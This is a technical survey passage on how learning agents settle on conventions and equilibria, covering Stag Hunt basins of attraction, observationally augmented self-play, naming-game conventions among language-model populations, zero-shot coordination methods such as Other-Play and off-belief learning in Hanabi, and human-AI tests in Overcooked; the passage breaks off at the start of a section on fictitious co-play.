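Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting yields 5p on average and foraging yields 1, so hunting is better when p exceeds 1/5. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) uses this threshold to work out which initial beliefs lead to each equilibrium. If both players initially believe p is above 1/5, they hunt, see each other hunt, and become more confident that the other will hunt again. If initial beliefs are spread evenly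 between 0 and 1, this happens 64% of the time. Both players start below the threshold 4% of the time, and in the remaining 32% the outcome depends on the update rule.

The threshold also depends on the payoff for hunting alone. If a lone hunter lost 9 points instead of getting 0, hunting would be the better choice only when p exceeded 5/7, and both players would start above that threshold just 8% of the time. Joint hunting would still earn each player 5 points, and joint foraging would still earn each player 1. The payoff for an outcome can therefore determine which convention agents learn, even if that outcome never occurs once they have learned it.

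Joint hunting is hard to learn on a grid, though with payoffs of 5, 1 and 0 it should be easy. Lerer and Peysakhovich placed two agents, two plants and a stag on an 8-by-8 board for 100 rounds. An agent earns 1 point for stepping on a plant. If both agents step on the stag in the same round, each earns 5 points, but an agent that steps on it alone earns nothing. The stag then reappears elsewhere, so the first agent to arrive cannot wait there for the second.

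By a rough calculation, an untrained partner that wanders at random is on the stag's square in about one round in 64, far below the one in five that would make hunting worthwhile. An agent that walks to the stag can therefore expect about 0.08 points (5/64) on arrival, compared with 1 point for a plant. Two wandering agents land on the stag together about once in 4,096 rounds, or once every 41 games, while each steps on a plant about three times per game. Both agents therefore learn to forage long before they have much evidence about hunting, and once one forages, hunting becomes even less rewarding for the other.

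A learner's aversion to risk also affects which equilibrium it reaches. In another dynamic Stag Hunt, hunting together yields 4, foraging 2 and hunting alone 0, so hunting has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts with probability above one half. According to *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), agents with little risk aversion learned to hunt in self-play and achieved team returns near 60. Strongly risk-averse agents learned to forage and achieved about 20, but their returns fell little when a partner behaved erratically, while the hunters' returns fell a lot.

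Developers can also deliberately enlarge a basin. Peysakhovich and Lerer made agents prosocial by adding part of the partner's reward to their own. When the two rewards have equal weight, the threshold in the table above falls from 1/5 to 1/10. In their experiments with a payoff table, making one of the two agents prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. On a grid where the stag chases the nearest agent and injures a lone hunter, making only one prosocial helped little, because the chased agent usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

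Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, instead changed the update rule by adding a term that accounts for how an agent's policy will influence its partner's later learning. In a payoff-table Stag Hunt, ordinary training reached joint hunting from 27.0% of 441 starting points, and training with the extra term reached it from 42.6%. Both this method and prosocial rewards steer agents toward an equilibrium that the developer already prefers, but neither helps the developer find out which convention people follow, such as which side of the road they drive on.

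### Using observations to choose the basin

Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed getting that information from a small record of actions by the group the agent will join. In principle, a developer could list every equilibrium of the game and pick the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. This is impractical in any sizeable game, so the researchers looked for a way to make ordinary learning reach the right equilibrium.

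One option is to force the agents to take the recorded action in every recorded situation throughout training. This can create equilibria that the original game does not have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. The game has two conventions, everyone on A and everyone on B. If the developer forces one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B. Each of the four earns 3 points and would earn only 1 by switching, so they stay. The forced agent earns nothing and would earn 4 by switching to B, but the training rule forbids it.

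Alternatively, the developer can use the record only to set the starting point. The developer starts with a random policy, replaces its actions with the recorded ones wherever the record has them, and then runs best-response dynamics. Any point where the dynamics settle is an equilibrium of the original game. The driving game has only one situation, so a single observation of a driver keeping left is enough to make both drivers keep left. The driver whose action was replaced starts on the left, and the other's best response is to keep left too.

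Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that this helps in games with what they call Markov strategic complements. A game has this property if, whenever one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response also moves closer or stays the same. One policy is closer to a convention than another if it takes the convention's action wherever the two policies differ. The theorem covers two-player games with incompatible equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and it assumes that best-response dynamics always converge. Under these conditions, observations of a convention never shrink its basin, and at least one possible observation makes it larger.

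The proof has two steps:

1. Take a starting policy that already leads to the convention, and overwrite some of its actions with recorded ones. The new policy is closer to the convention, so the partner's best response to it is at least as close as before, and so is every later response. The original sequence ends at the convention itself. The new sequence must end there too, since nothing is closer to the convention than the convention.
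2. Take a starting policy that leads elsewhere, and replace its actions with the convention's, one situation at a time. After the last replacement the policy is the convention, which lies in its own basin. Some replacement along the way must therefore have carried the policy into the basin, and a record that includes that situation will do the same.

The theorem doesn't specify which observation is decisive or how much the basin grows. The complements property can also fail in ordinary-looking traffic. Suppose that, by convention, main-road drivers slow for a speed bump and then go first while side-road drivers wait. An untrained main-road agent races over the bump and through the junction, but would stop at the line if it arrived slowly. The side-road driver's best response to this agent is to wait, as the convention requires. If the record corrects only the agent's approach speed, the agent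 slows down and stops, and the side-road driver's best response is now to pull out, against the convention.

Neural networks raise a further problem, because a developer cannot overwrite a network's action in one situation without affecting others. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore keep the observations in the training objective. In their method, observationally augmented self-play, each agent i adjusts its policy to increase

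J_i(π) + λ × Σ log π_i(a | s)

where J_i(π) is the agent's expected reward when all agents follow the policies π. The sum runs over the recorded pairs of situation s and action a for that agent, and λ sets the weight of imitation relative to reward. The method is a relative of KL regularization, which pulls the learner toward a cloned policy instead of toward the recorded actions directly.

A constant λ can, in theory, create new equilibria just as forcing does. Reducing λ to zero over the course of training avoids this, and Shcherbinin and colleagues fade out their extra term for the same reason. Fading made no detectable difference in their Stag Hunt: joint hunting emerged from 42.5% of starting points with it and 41.25% without. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ fixed at 1, and their agents still coordinated with their partners.

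Fading out λ is safe if the recorded convention is an equilibrium under the training reward, because the agents then have no reason to leave it. But if people care about something the reward omits, their convention may not be an equilibrium in the simulator, and agents may drift away from it once they train on reward alone.

### Three experiments with small records

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in three simulated games. In each, they trained a group of agents and sampled a few of its actions, then trained a new agent with those samples and placed it with the original group. For comparison, they trained agents by self-play alone and by cloning alone.

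In the traffic game, ten agents move around a grid of roads and see only what is near them. An agent earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent. In some of the 20 self-play runs the agents learned to drive on the left, and in the others on the right. With 20 observations, two from each agent in the group, agents trained by augmented self-play learned to drive on the group's side and earned nearly as much as agents that had trained together.

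Cloning the same 20 observations did not produce a competent driver. A cloned driver has to learn how to steer, avoid collisions and find its goal from the observations alone. In augmented self-play, the agent learns all of that from the reward and needs the observations only to determine which of two conventions to use.

The second is the communication game, in which only the speaker knows which landmark is the goal and the listener has to move there. There are 6,840 possible codes, and identifying one takes about 13 yes-or-no answers. A speaker and listener from separate training runs are therefore very unlikely to share a code by chance, and such pairs did poorly. With a fairly small number of observations, augmented self-play learned either role well enough to work with an existing partner.

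This game also contains the one case in which cloning was enough, that of the speaker. The speaker's policy has only three entries, one symbol per landmark. Ten randomly chosen observations include all three landmarks about 95% of the time, which gives the clone the whole policy. The listener must also know how to move from any position toward any landmark. With fewer than 1,024 observations, cloned listeners scored below the range of the researchers' chart.

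The third game is the grid Stag Hunt described above. No self-play run produced joint hunting, so the researchers had to create hunting partners by changing the rewards to 0 for plants and 0.1 for reaching the stag alone. They then trained new agents under the original rewards, using samples of the hunters' behaviour. With a moderate amount of data, these agents often learned to hunt, and their scores with a hunting partner came close to those of two hunters trained together. They also scored higher than pairs trained together by self-play, which only foraged, while cloning alone failed again.

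The Stag Hunt result is the most informative of the three because the observations made it possible to learn a convention that self-play did not find by itself. In traffic, a developer could run self-play several times and keep an agent that drives on the correct side. Repeating the runs would not have helped in the Stag Hunt, because none of them reached the partners' convention.

All three games are small, however, and every partner was a trained network that followed its convention consistently. The samples also came from the same agents that the newcomer would meet, whereas twenty observations of real drivers could include mistakes or habits from different cities. The theorem does not resolve this uncertainty, since it concerns two players who compute exact best responses, while the experiments used neural networks, gradual updates and, in traffic, ten agents. The experiments thus support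 the idea that a little data can determine which equilibrium training reaches when the group clearly follows one, but they provide less evidence about how much data is needed when people follow a convention only roughly.

### Learning from actions without their context

Augmented self-play requires data on what each recorded agent observed as well as what it did. On a road, what drivers observed can be hard to record. A French visitor to England, for example, can see that cars keep left without knowing what each driver saw or was thinking about. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, call such observations unpaired, because they contain actions without the situations that prompted them.

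Like MAGAIL, their method trains a discriminator to distinguish recorded behaviour from the new agent's, but this discriminator takes only actions as input. The agent is rewarded for doing well in self-play, for matching whatever paired observations are available, and for actions that the discriminator misclassifies as recorded. To earn this last reward consistently, the agent has to take each action about as often as the group does.

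Matching frequencies can rule out a large share of possible policies. Suppose there are six equally common situations and two actions, which gives 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies. If the group takes each action half the time, 20 policies fit. If it takes one action in five of the six situations, only 6 fit, and if it always takes the same action, only 1 does. Unpaired data are therefore most useful for lopsided conventions, such as always keeping left, and least useful when the group uses every action equally often.

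Tucker and colleagues tested the method on a speaker and an actor moving to a target, on image compression, and on a game in which three agents must each pull a different lever. In the speaker and actor task, agents trained with two to four paired examples and 4,096 unpaired ones worked significantly better with existing partners than agents trained by augmented self-play or cloning. In each of the three tasks, for at least one number of paired examples, the method did as well as competing methods did with twice as many.

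Unpaired data alone were not enough. In the image task, one network compresses pictures of handwritten digits into codes, another reconstructs the pictures, and the convention is which code stands for which digit. Without paired examples, a new network learned codes with the right overall pattern but attached them to the wrong digits. Eight paired examples corrected this in a simple version of the task. Too few unpaired examples can also do harm. With only one, training against the discriminator would lead the agent to repeat a single action everywhere.

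### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models may share human conventions from the start because they learn from human writing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested what happens when that writing offers no agreed answer. Groups of 24 copies of one model played a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they did not. Each copy saw its last five interactions but had no information about the rest of the group.

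All four models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, reached a group-wide convention. Some letters became the convention far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference before interacting. In one two-letter test, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time at first, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third interaction, they chose it about 56% of the time.

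The bias toward M came from how the model reacted to mixed experience. After two mismatches in which a copy had played M and then Q, it chose M next 85% of the time. After two mismatches in which it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Such small asymmetries add up over many meetings and give M the larger basin of attraction. A developer who tested single copies without any history would have seen no bias.

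Later work found that different models can reach different conventions. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had groups of models choose between two words. Given "her" and "his", Qwen groups and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o groups and Llama groups settled on "his", although individual copies of the four models had nearly the same initial tendencies. Chance mattered less in larger groups. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and word pair, all groups of the same model that reached agreement chose the same word. Training on human text did not lead the four models to the same choice. But people have no convention for this game, so the result doesn't show that models would abandon a human convention that their training text describes.

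Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognize the naming game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that the models, when asked, responded that they were playing a single opponent. They would then have reason to repeat the first choice that worked, which in a group would leave different pairs stuck on different names. A model also could not predict which name will win just from remembering that such games end in agreement.

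Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested the objection on 12 small open models, 10 of which formed conventions. In five of them, copies matched in all of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list, which suggested that they were not negotiating. But every copy had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each copy, the five models still settled on the same name as before, but took 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. Much of the agreement therefore comes from a preference that copies of one model share, and the rest from interaction. People who meet a model for the first time may not share that preference.

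Groups of models can also abandon a convention after settling on it. Flint Ashery and colleagues added copies that always used the rival name, and measured how many were needed to make the rest of the group switch. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the name. Groups of Llama 3.1 that had settled on the weaker name switched without any added copies.

The outcome can also depend on which agents interact. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents on networks, using choice probabilities extracted from four models. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network. In the other two, both involving GPT-4o, the winner depended on the network. Groups of 100,000 always settled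 on "she" when any two agents could meet, and always on "he" when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. The network also affected how easily a minority could overturn a convention. On the network with the most uneven connections, a minority typically needed to make up 35% of the agents if it consisted of the least connected ones, but only 3% if it consisted of the best connected.

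## Coordinating with unfamiliar partners without human data

The methods described so far for matching a group's convention all need some record of how the group behaves. A self-driving car that meets another company's car may have no such record. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, framed it as a problem for designers, such as firms that build self-driving cars separately. The firms cannot agree in advance on what to do in every new traffic situation, but they can agree on a general training method, and they need one that would let their cars work together.

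### What cross-play reveals

Cross-play means testing an agent with partners from separate training runs. Suppose three self-play runs of the two-driver game end with both drivers on the left, the right and the left, respectively. The table gives each driver's payoff when one driver comes from the run in the row and the other from the run in the column.

| | Run 1 (left) | Run 2 (right) | Run 3 (left) |
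|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (left)** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Run 2 (right)** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (left)** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal contains the self-play scores, which are all perfect. The cross-play score is the average of the other cells, 1/3. Runs with the same convention score well together, so the table also shows which runs agree. In longer games, scores can also be low because a partner's habits lead an agent into off-path situations where it never learned to act.

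### Hanabi

The standard test for this problem has been Hanabi, the cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card in the piles, so the maximum is 25. With two players, each holds five cards. On each turn, a player does one of the following:

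- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a number and points out every card in a teammate's hand that matches it. This uses up one of eight shared tokens.
- Discard a card and draw another, which recovers a token.
- Play a card, even an unknown one, and draw another. If the card comes next in its colour, it joins the pile. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

Completing a pile also recovers a token. The game ends when all five piles are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after the deck runs out. A team that loses all its lives scores 0 under the published rules, though some researchers count the cards it had already played.

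Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the number of all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players therefore give hints an extra meaning. If two partners point out a card's colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this". Another pair could use the same hint to mean "keep this".

Bard and colleagues trained agents by self-play for 20 billion steps and paired ten of the best from separate runs. The agents scored 20 points or more with copies of themselves, but typically only slightly above zero with each other. One agent used colour hints to mean that the partner could discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

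A second learning algorithm, Rainbow, learned nearly the same strategy in every run, usually using a number hint to mean "play your newest card". Bard and colleagues suggest that its very short memory left few other strategies to learn. Rainbow agents would presumably do well in cross-play with one another, but they also did badly with agents from the first algorithm. A cross-play score therefore depends on how varied the tested partners are.

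### Other-Play and the odd lever

Hu and colleagues introduce their method, Other-Play, with a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, but only if both strangers choose the same lever.

Suppose two players score only if they choose the same one of ten levers, where nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and two copies of the agent score 1. Strangers who have no shared names for the levers can't coordinate on a particular one of the nine, so if they try, they match one time in nine and average 0.11. They can both identify the tenth lever because its payoff is unique, so they can choose it and score 0.9 every time.

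Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If each stranger chooses the odd lever with probability x and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, they earn on average

0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9

This equals 0.11 when x is 0 and 0.9 when x is 1. The curve bends upward, so its maximum is at x = 1. By the same calculation, the odd lever would be the best choice even if it paid only 0.12.

The result depends on the partner reasoning the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the best partner for a random self-play agent would choose among the nine levers at random. That partner would earn 1/9 on average, while an agent that chose the odd lever would earn nothing.

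Other-Play turns the strangers' reasoning into a training procedure:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling situations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers.
2. In each training game, each agent gets its own random relabelling and sees and acts through it.
3. The agents learn by ordinary reinforcement learning.

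Training maximizes the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ, where J is the expected reward and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" is paired with a partner whose lever 3 may be any of the nine, so it earns 1/9 on average. No relabelling moves the odd lever, so an agent that pulls it earns 0.9.

In the two-driver game, left and right are symmetric. Other-Play's relabelling flips the partner's side in half of the training games, so every policy averages 1/2 and neither side is favoured. A distinctive third option would help. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that can avoid each other by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Robots trained separately by self-play would crash in half of their encounters, but slowing down has no mirror image, so robots that have not trained together can coordinate on it.

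In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, a strong self-play method, and tried training the network to also predict whether its cards are playable. They trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
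| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by less than 0.2 points, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. The prediction task alone raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play alone did. Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents relying more on the literal information in hints. Other-Play also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't disrupt this convention because it treats all colours alike.

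Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent, which also used the prediction task, and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting cards played before the team lost its last life. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. On matched decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times. An earlier hand-written program designed for human partners had averaged around 15 points.

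The self-play agent in this test had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. It still did poorly with people, so a high cross-play score within one family of agents is weak evidence of compatibility with humans. The test also compared just one agent of each kind, which makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to Other-Play.

### Off-belief learning

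Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, instead restricted what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. In their method, each agent acts as if a fixed policy, π₀, had chosen all past actions and as if everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. The value of an action a after a history h is

Q(a | h) = Σ P₀(s | h) × V(s, a)

P₀(s | h) is the probability that the true situation is s if π₀ produced the history h. V(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in situation s and following π₁ afterwards.

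If π₀ acts at random, past choices contain no hidden messages. Suppose a player learns that a card is green before anyone has played a green card. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the card is playable with probability 0.3, ignoring the other cards in view, and the player keeps it. A player who assumed that hints point to playable cards would play it.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can quit for 1 point, switch on a light that Bob can see, leave the light off, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Bob then either guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or quits for 0.5 points.

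Self-play agents use the free light as a code. In about half of the runs it means "cat" and in the others "dog", so pairs from separate runs score either 10 or −10. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. A guess would then score 0 on average, so he quits for 0.5 points. Alice does better by removing the wall, since Bob will see the animal and guess correctly, leaving them with 10 − 5 = 5 points. All runs find this solution. An agent trained to play well with a random partner would instead quit for 1 point, because a random Bob might guess wrong even after seeing the animal.

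An agent that reads actions only literally misses useful information, so Hu and colleagues repeat the procedure. Level 1 starts from random play, level 2 interprets past actions as if a level 1 player had chosen them, and so on. Since a level 1 player gives useful hints, a level 2 player can infer that a hinted card probably matters. Conventions return, but each level builds them from the level below. Hu and colleagues prove that a given starting policy π₀ leads to only one level 1 policy π₁, provided that agents choose with a little randomness. Separate runs should therefore develop the same conventions.

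Experiments in Hanabi compared agents at levels 1 to 4 with Other-Play. They also paired the agents with a human proxy, a policy cloned from human games.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

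At level 1, a team can score nearly 21 points without conventions. Higher levels add about three points in self-play and lose almost none of their score in cross-play, but their scores with the human proxy level off below 17. These levels rely on conventions nearly as much as people do, though they may use different ones. Fukushima and Puphal report that plays exceed the literal prediction by 1.6 percentage points at level 1 and 21.7 at level 5, compared with 26.2 for people.

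Off-belief learning cannot determine which side of the road to drive on either. When both drivers choose at once, there are no past actions to reinterpret, so the method reduces to self-play and may end on either side. Hu and colleagues suggest having the players choose in turn, with the first choice hidden from the second player. In the driving game, the second driver then assumes that the first acted at random, so has no reason to prefer a side and tosses a coin. The first driver anticipates this and does the same. This solution is unique, but its expected reward is only 1/2. If the assumed policy, π₀, kept left instead of acting at random, both drivers would keep left, but the designer would first have to know that people there keep left.

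### Why ties still need breaking

Hu and colleagues argued in 2020 that Other-Play is the best rule for designers who share no labels. Treutlein and colleagues examined this claim by defining the label-free coordination problem. Each designer receives the same game, but with its situations, actions and players renamed at random. Each then trains a full set of agents and keeps one. The chosen agents then play the original game together. The task is to find the learning algorithm that gives the best average result when every designer uses it.

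Other-Play can fail this test because it may have several best policies. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game that has two identical levers. Players gain 1 for choosing the same lever and lose 1 for choosing different ones, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they match, they can tell the levers apart in the second round because they have both pulled one of them. They can then coordinate equally well by both repeating that lever or both switching to the other.

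Repeating and switching after a first-round match are equally good strategies if both players use the same one. Half the time the players match in the first round and score 2 in total. Otherwise they lose 1 and choose at random again, which adds 0 on average, so the overall average is 1/2. If one player repeats and the other switches, a first-round match leads to a total of 0, and the average falls to −1/2. Some Other-Play runs learned to repeat and others learned to switch, so some pairs of agents from different runs clashed. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that similar ties may explain why agents trained with plain Other-Play scored more than 8 points lower in Hanabi in cross-play than in self-play.

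A shared rule for ranking tied policies solves the problem, and Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play with such a rule is optimal. In their experiments, the rule was a neural network with fixed random weights. Each designer trained up to 32 policies and kept the one the network scored highest. Agents chosen this way coordinated almost perfectly.

They nevertheless find this solution unsatisfactory, because agreeing on the network's weights is as arbitrary as agreeing to pull lever 3, and the setting was meant to exclude arbitrary agreements. A rule such as "repeat what worked" is more acceptable, since designers might arrive at it independently. They therefore propose letting designers share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, though they admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

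### Labels and focal points

People usually have labels for their options. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed how people coordinate without communicating, for example when two friends lose each other in New York and each has to guess where the other will go. A famous landmark can be a good choice even though the payoffs don't favour it, because each friend expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

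Other-Play can fail with human partners when people share a focal point. Suppose one of the nine levers worth 1 is painted red. Two people might both choose it and earn 1. Self-play agents settle on any of the nine and also earn 1 with their own copies. Other-Play agents ignore the paint, choose the one lever worth 0.9, and earn that amount. All of these outcomes are equilibria, but the Other-Play outcome differs from both the human choice and the usual result of self-play. With a person who chooses red, an Other-Play agent always gets 0, while a self-play agent matches them one time in nine.

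Defenders of zero-shot coordination accept that labels help people who share a culture. In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues describe their setting as the special case in which partners lack that shared context. Treutlein and colleagues still aim for coordination with people, but they are looking for general principles behind human-like learning rather than a separate model of human behaviour for each problem. *Off-Belief Learning* gives one example of such a principle, which is that people may rely on simple, literal communication when they meet a new partner.

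This reply is convincing for parts of Hanabi, where a hint has a literal meaning that any partner can use. It is much less convincing for choosing which side of the road to drive on, because the driving game favours neither side and no general principle can replace information about the local convention.

### Language models as unfamiliar partners

Language models reintroduce labels because they read a description of the game in words. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps, using nine small coordination games, including the cat-and-dog game, and two kinds of agent. A text agent chooses each action after reading the situation, while a code agent writes a program for both players in advance. They instructed the models to do well with independently developed partners.

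GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 acted as code agents. The table gives average scores for four games and the score available from a safe strategy that needs no code.

| Game | Safe strategy | Program with itself | Two programs by one model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ten-round signalling game | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
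| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

In the cat-and-dog game, Gemini's programs always scored 10 with one another but averaged −1.63 with other models' programs. Many programs relied on alphabetical order, in which "cat" comes before "dog". But some wrongly put "on" before "off", so a lit bulb meant "cat", while others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so a lit bulb meant "dog". The order of the animals also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

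The two versions of Tiny Hanabi show when labels help. The first player holds card 1 or 2 and chooses A, B or C. The second player sees that choice before making their own. Choosing B is safe, but the players can earn 10 by using A and C as a code for the first player's card. In the symmetric version, A can stand for either card. Most programs used A for card 1 and C for card 2, so pairs of different models scored higher than the safe strategy, which methods without labels would choose. In the original version, only the reverse code, C for card 1 and A for card 2, guarantees 10. Some programs used it and others kept to alphabetical order, so pairs of different models scored lower than the safe strategy.

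In another game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher payoff. Both choices have a good rationale.

More capable models were not consistently better. As Alice in the cat-and-dog game, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 74% for Claude Opus 5. The much smaller Qwen3-14B removed it more than 95% of the time when it saw a dog. When GPT-5.2 was told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy, its rate fell to about 5%. It then nearly always switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to work out which animal it was.

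Hayler and colleagues also gave the agents a shared written principle, which told them to avoid any convention that an equivalent one could replace. They tested it on four models in every combination of roles in the cat-and-dog game. With the principle, all 16 combinations scored exactly 5, whereas without it their averages ranged from −1 to 7. Giving the agents examples of successful coordination in other games did not change that range. The principle clearly helped, but with only five games per combination, the test cannot rule out a small benefit from the examples.

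The principle can also prevent useful conventions from forming. In the ten-round game, partners can agree on a code early and use it afterwards. When paired with a copy of itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the principle and 50 with it, because it then took the safe option in every round. As in Treutlein and colleagues' proposal, developers share a general idea rather than code, but they still have to agree on it beforehand.

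The text agents also played a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers and a single life. In one game, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held another yellow 1, which was now useless, and had just drawn a playable red 1. Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to draw attention to the new card, but the hint also applied to the older yellow card. GPT-5.2 inferred that both cards were playable and played the older card first. The team lost its only life and scored 0.

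Hayler and colleagues trace the failure to the "Good Touch" principle, a convention among human Hanabi players that every hinted card is one the team will eventually play. GPT-5.2 relied on this convention, but Gemini did not. GPT-5.2 probably learned it from human writing. Human players can safely rely on it because both players follow it. Taken literally, the hint showed only that both cards were 1s, which did not make either safe to play.

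## Tests with human partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

Agents that coordinate well with other agents may still do badly with people. Researchers have studied this mainly in Hanabi and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, using either real players or human proxies as partners.

### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked in which two cooks move around a small grid. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The game has five kitchens, which require different kinds of coordination. One is a ring, where the cooks collide if one goes clockwise and the other anticlockwise. In another, neither cook can complete a dish alone.

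Carroll and colleagues collected 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They cloned one policy from half of the games to use as a training partner, and another from the rest to use as the human proxy in tests. They compared three main kinds of agent. The self-play agents trained with copies of themselves. The population agents trained in a group, where copies of the best agents periodically replaced the worst. The human-aware agents started with self-play and gradually switched to training with the first clone.

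The self-play and population agents scored far lower with the proxy than with their usual partners, and struggled to match the score of a clone playing in their place. Human-aware agents did much better, and agents trained with the proxy itself did better still, so the proxy's mistakes cannot fully explain the self-play agents' low scores. But relying on an exact model of the partner was risky. A planning program that used the first clone to predict its partner's moves often got stuck in loops with the proxy, although both clones came from the same set of games.

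Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The human-aware agents scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because people adapt. In a cramped kitchen, for example, self-play agents kept to one route to the serving counter even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to move. A clone reacts to its partner's moves, unlike the recorded cars in log replay, but it does not learn its partner's habits.

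Some of the failures look like clashes between conventions. In the ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction for a given task, and kept bumping into people who went the other way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, and would wait there for a person to collect the soup while that person was filling the bottom pot. Human-aware agents used both pots and often let the person choose the route.

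Carroll and colleagues also considered that practice with a clone might help simply because a clone acts more randomly than a trained agent. This would prepare an agent for more situations, whether or not the clone resembled a person. They thought this unlikely because population training, which should also make agents more robust, had not solved the problem. But they accepted that a wide enough range of training situations might recover most of the lost score.

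### Variety without human data

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found much stronger evidence for that possibility. Their method, fictitious co-play, has two stages:

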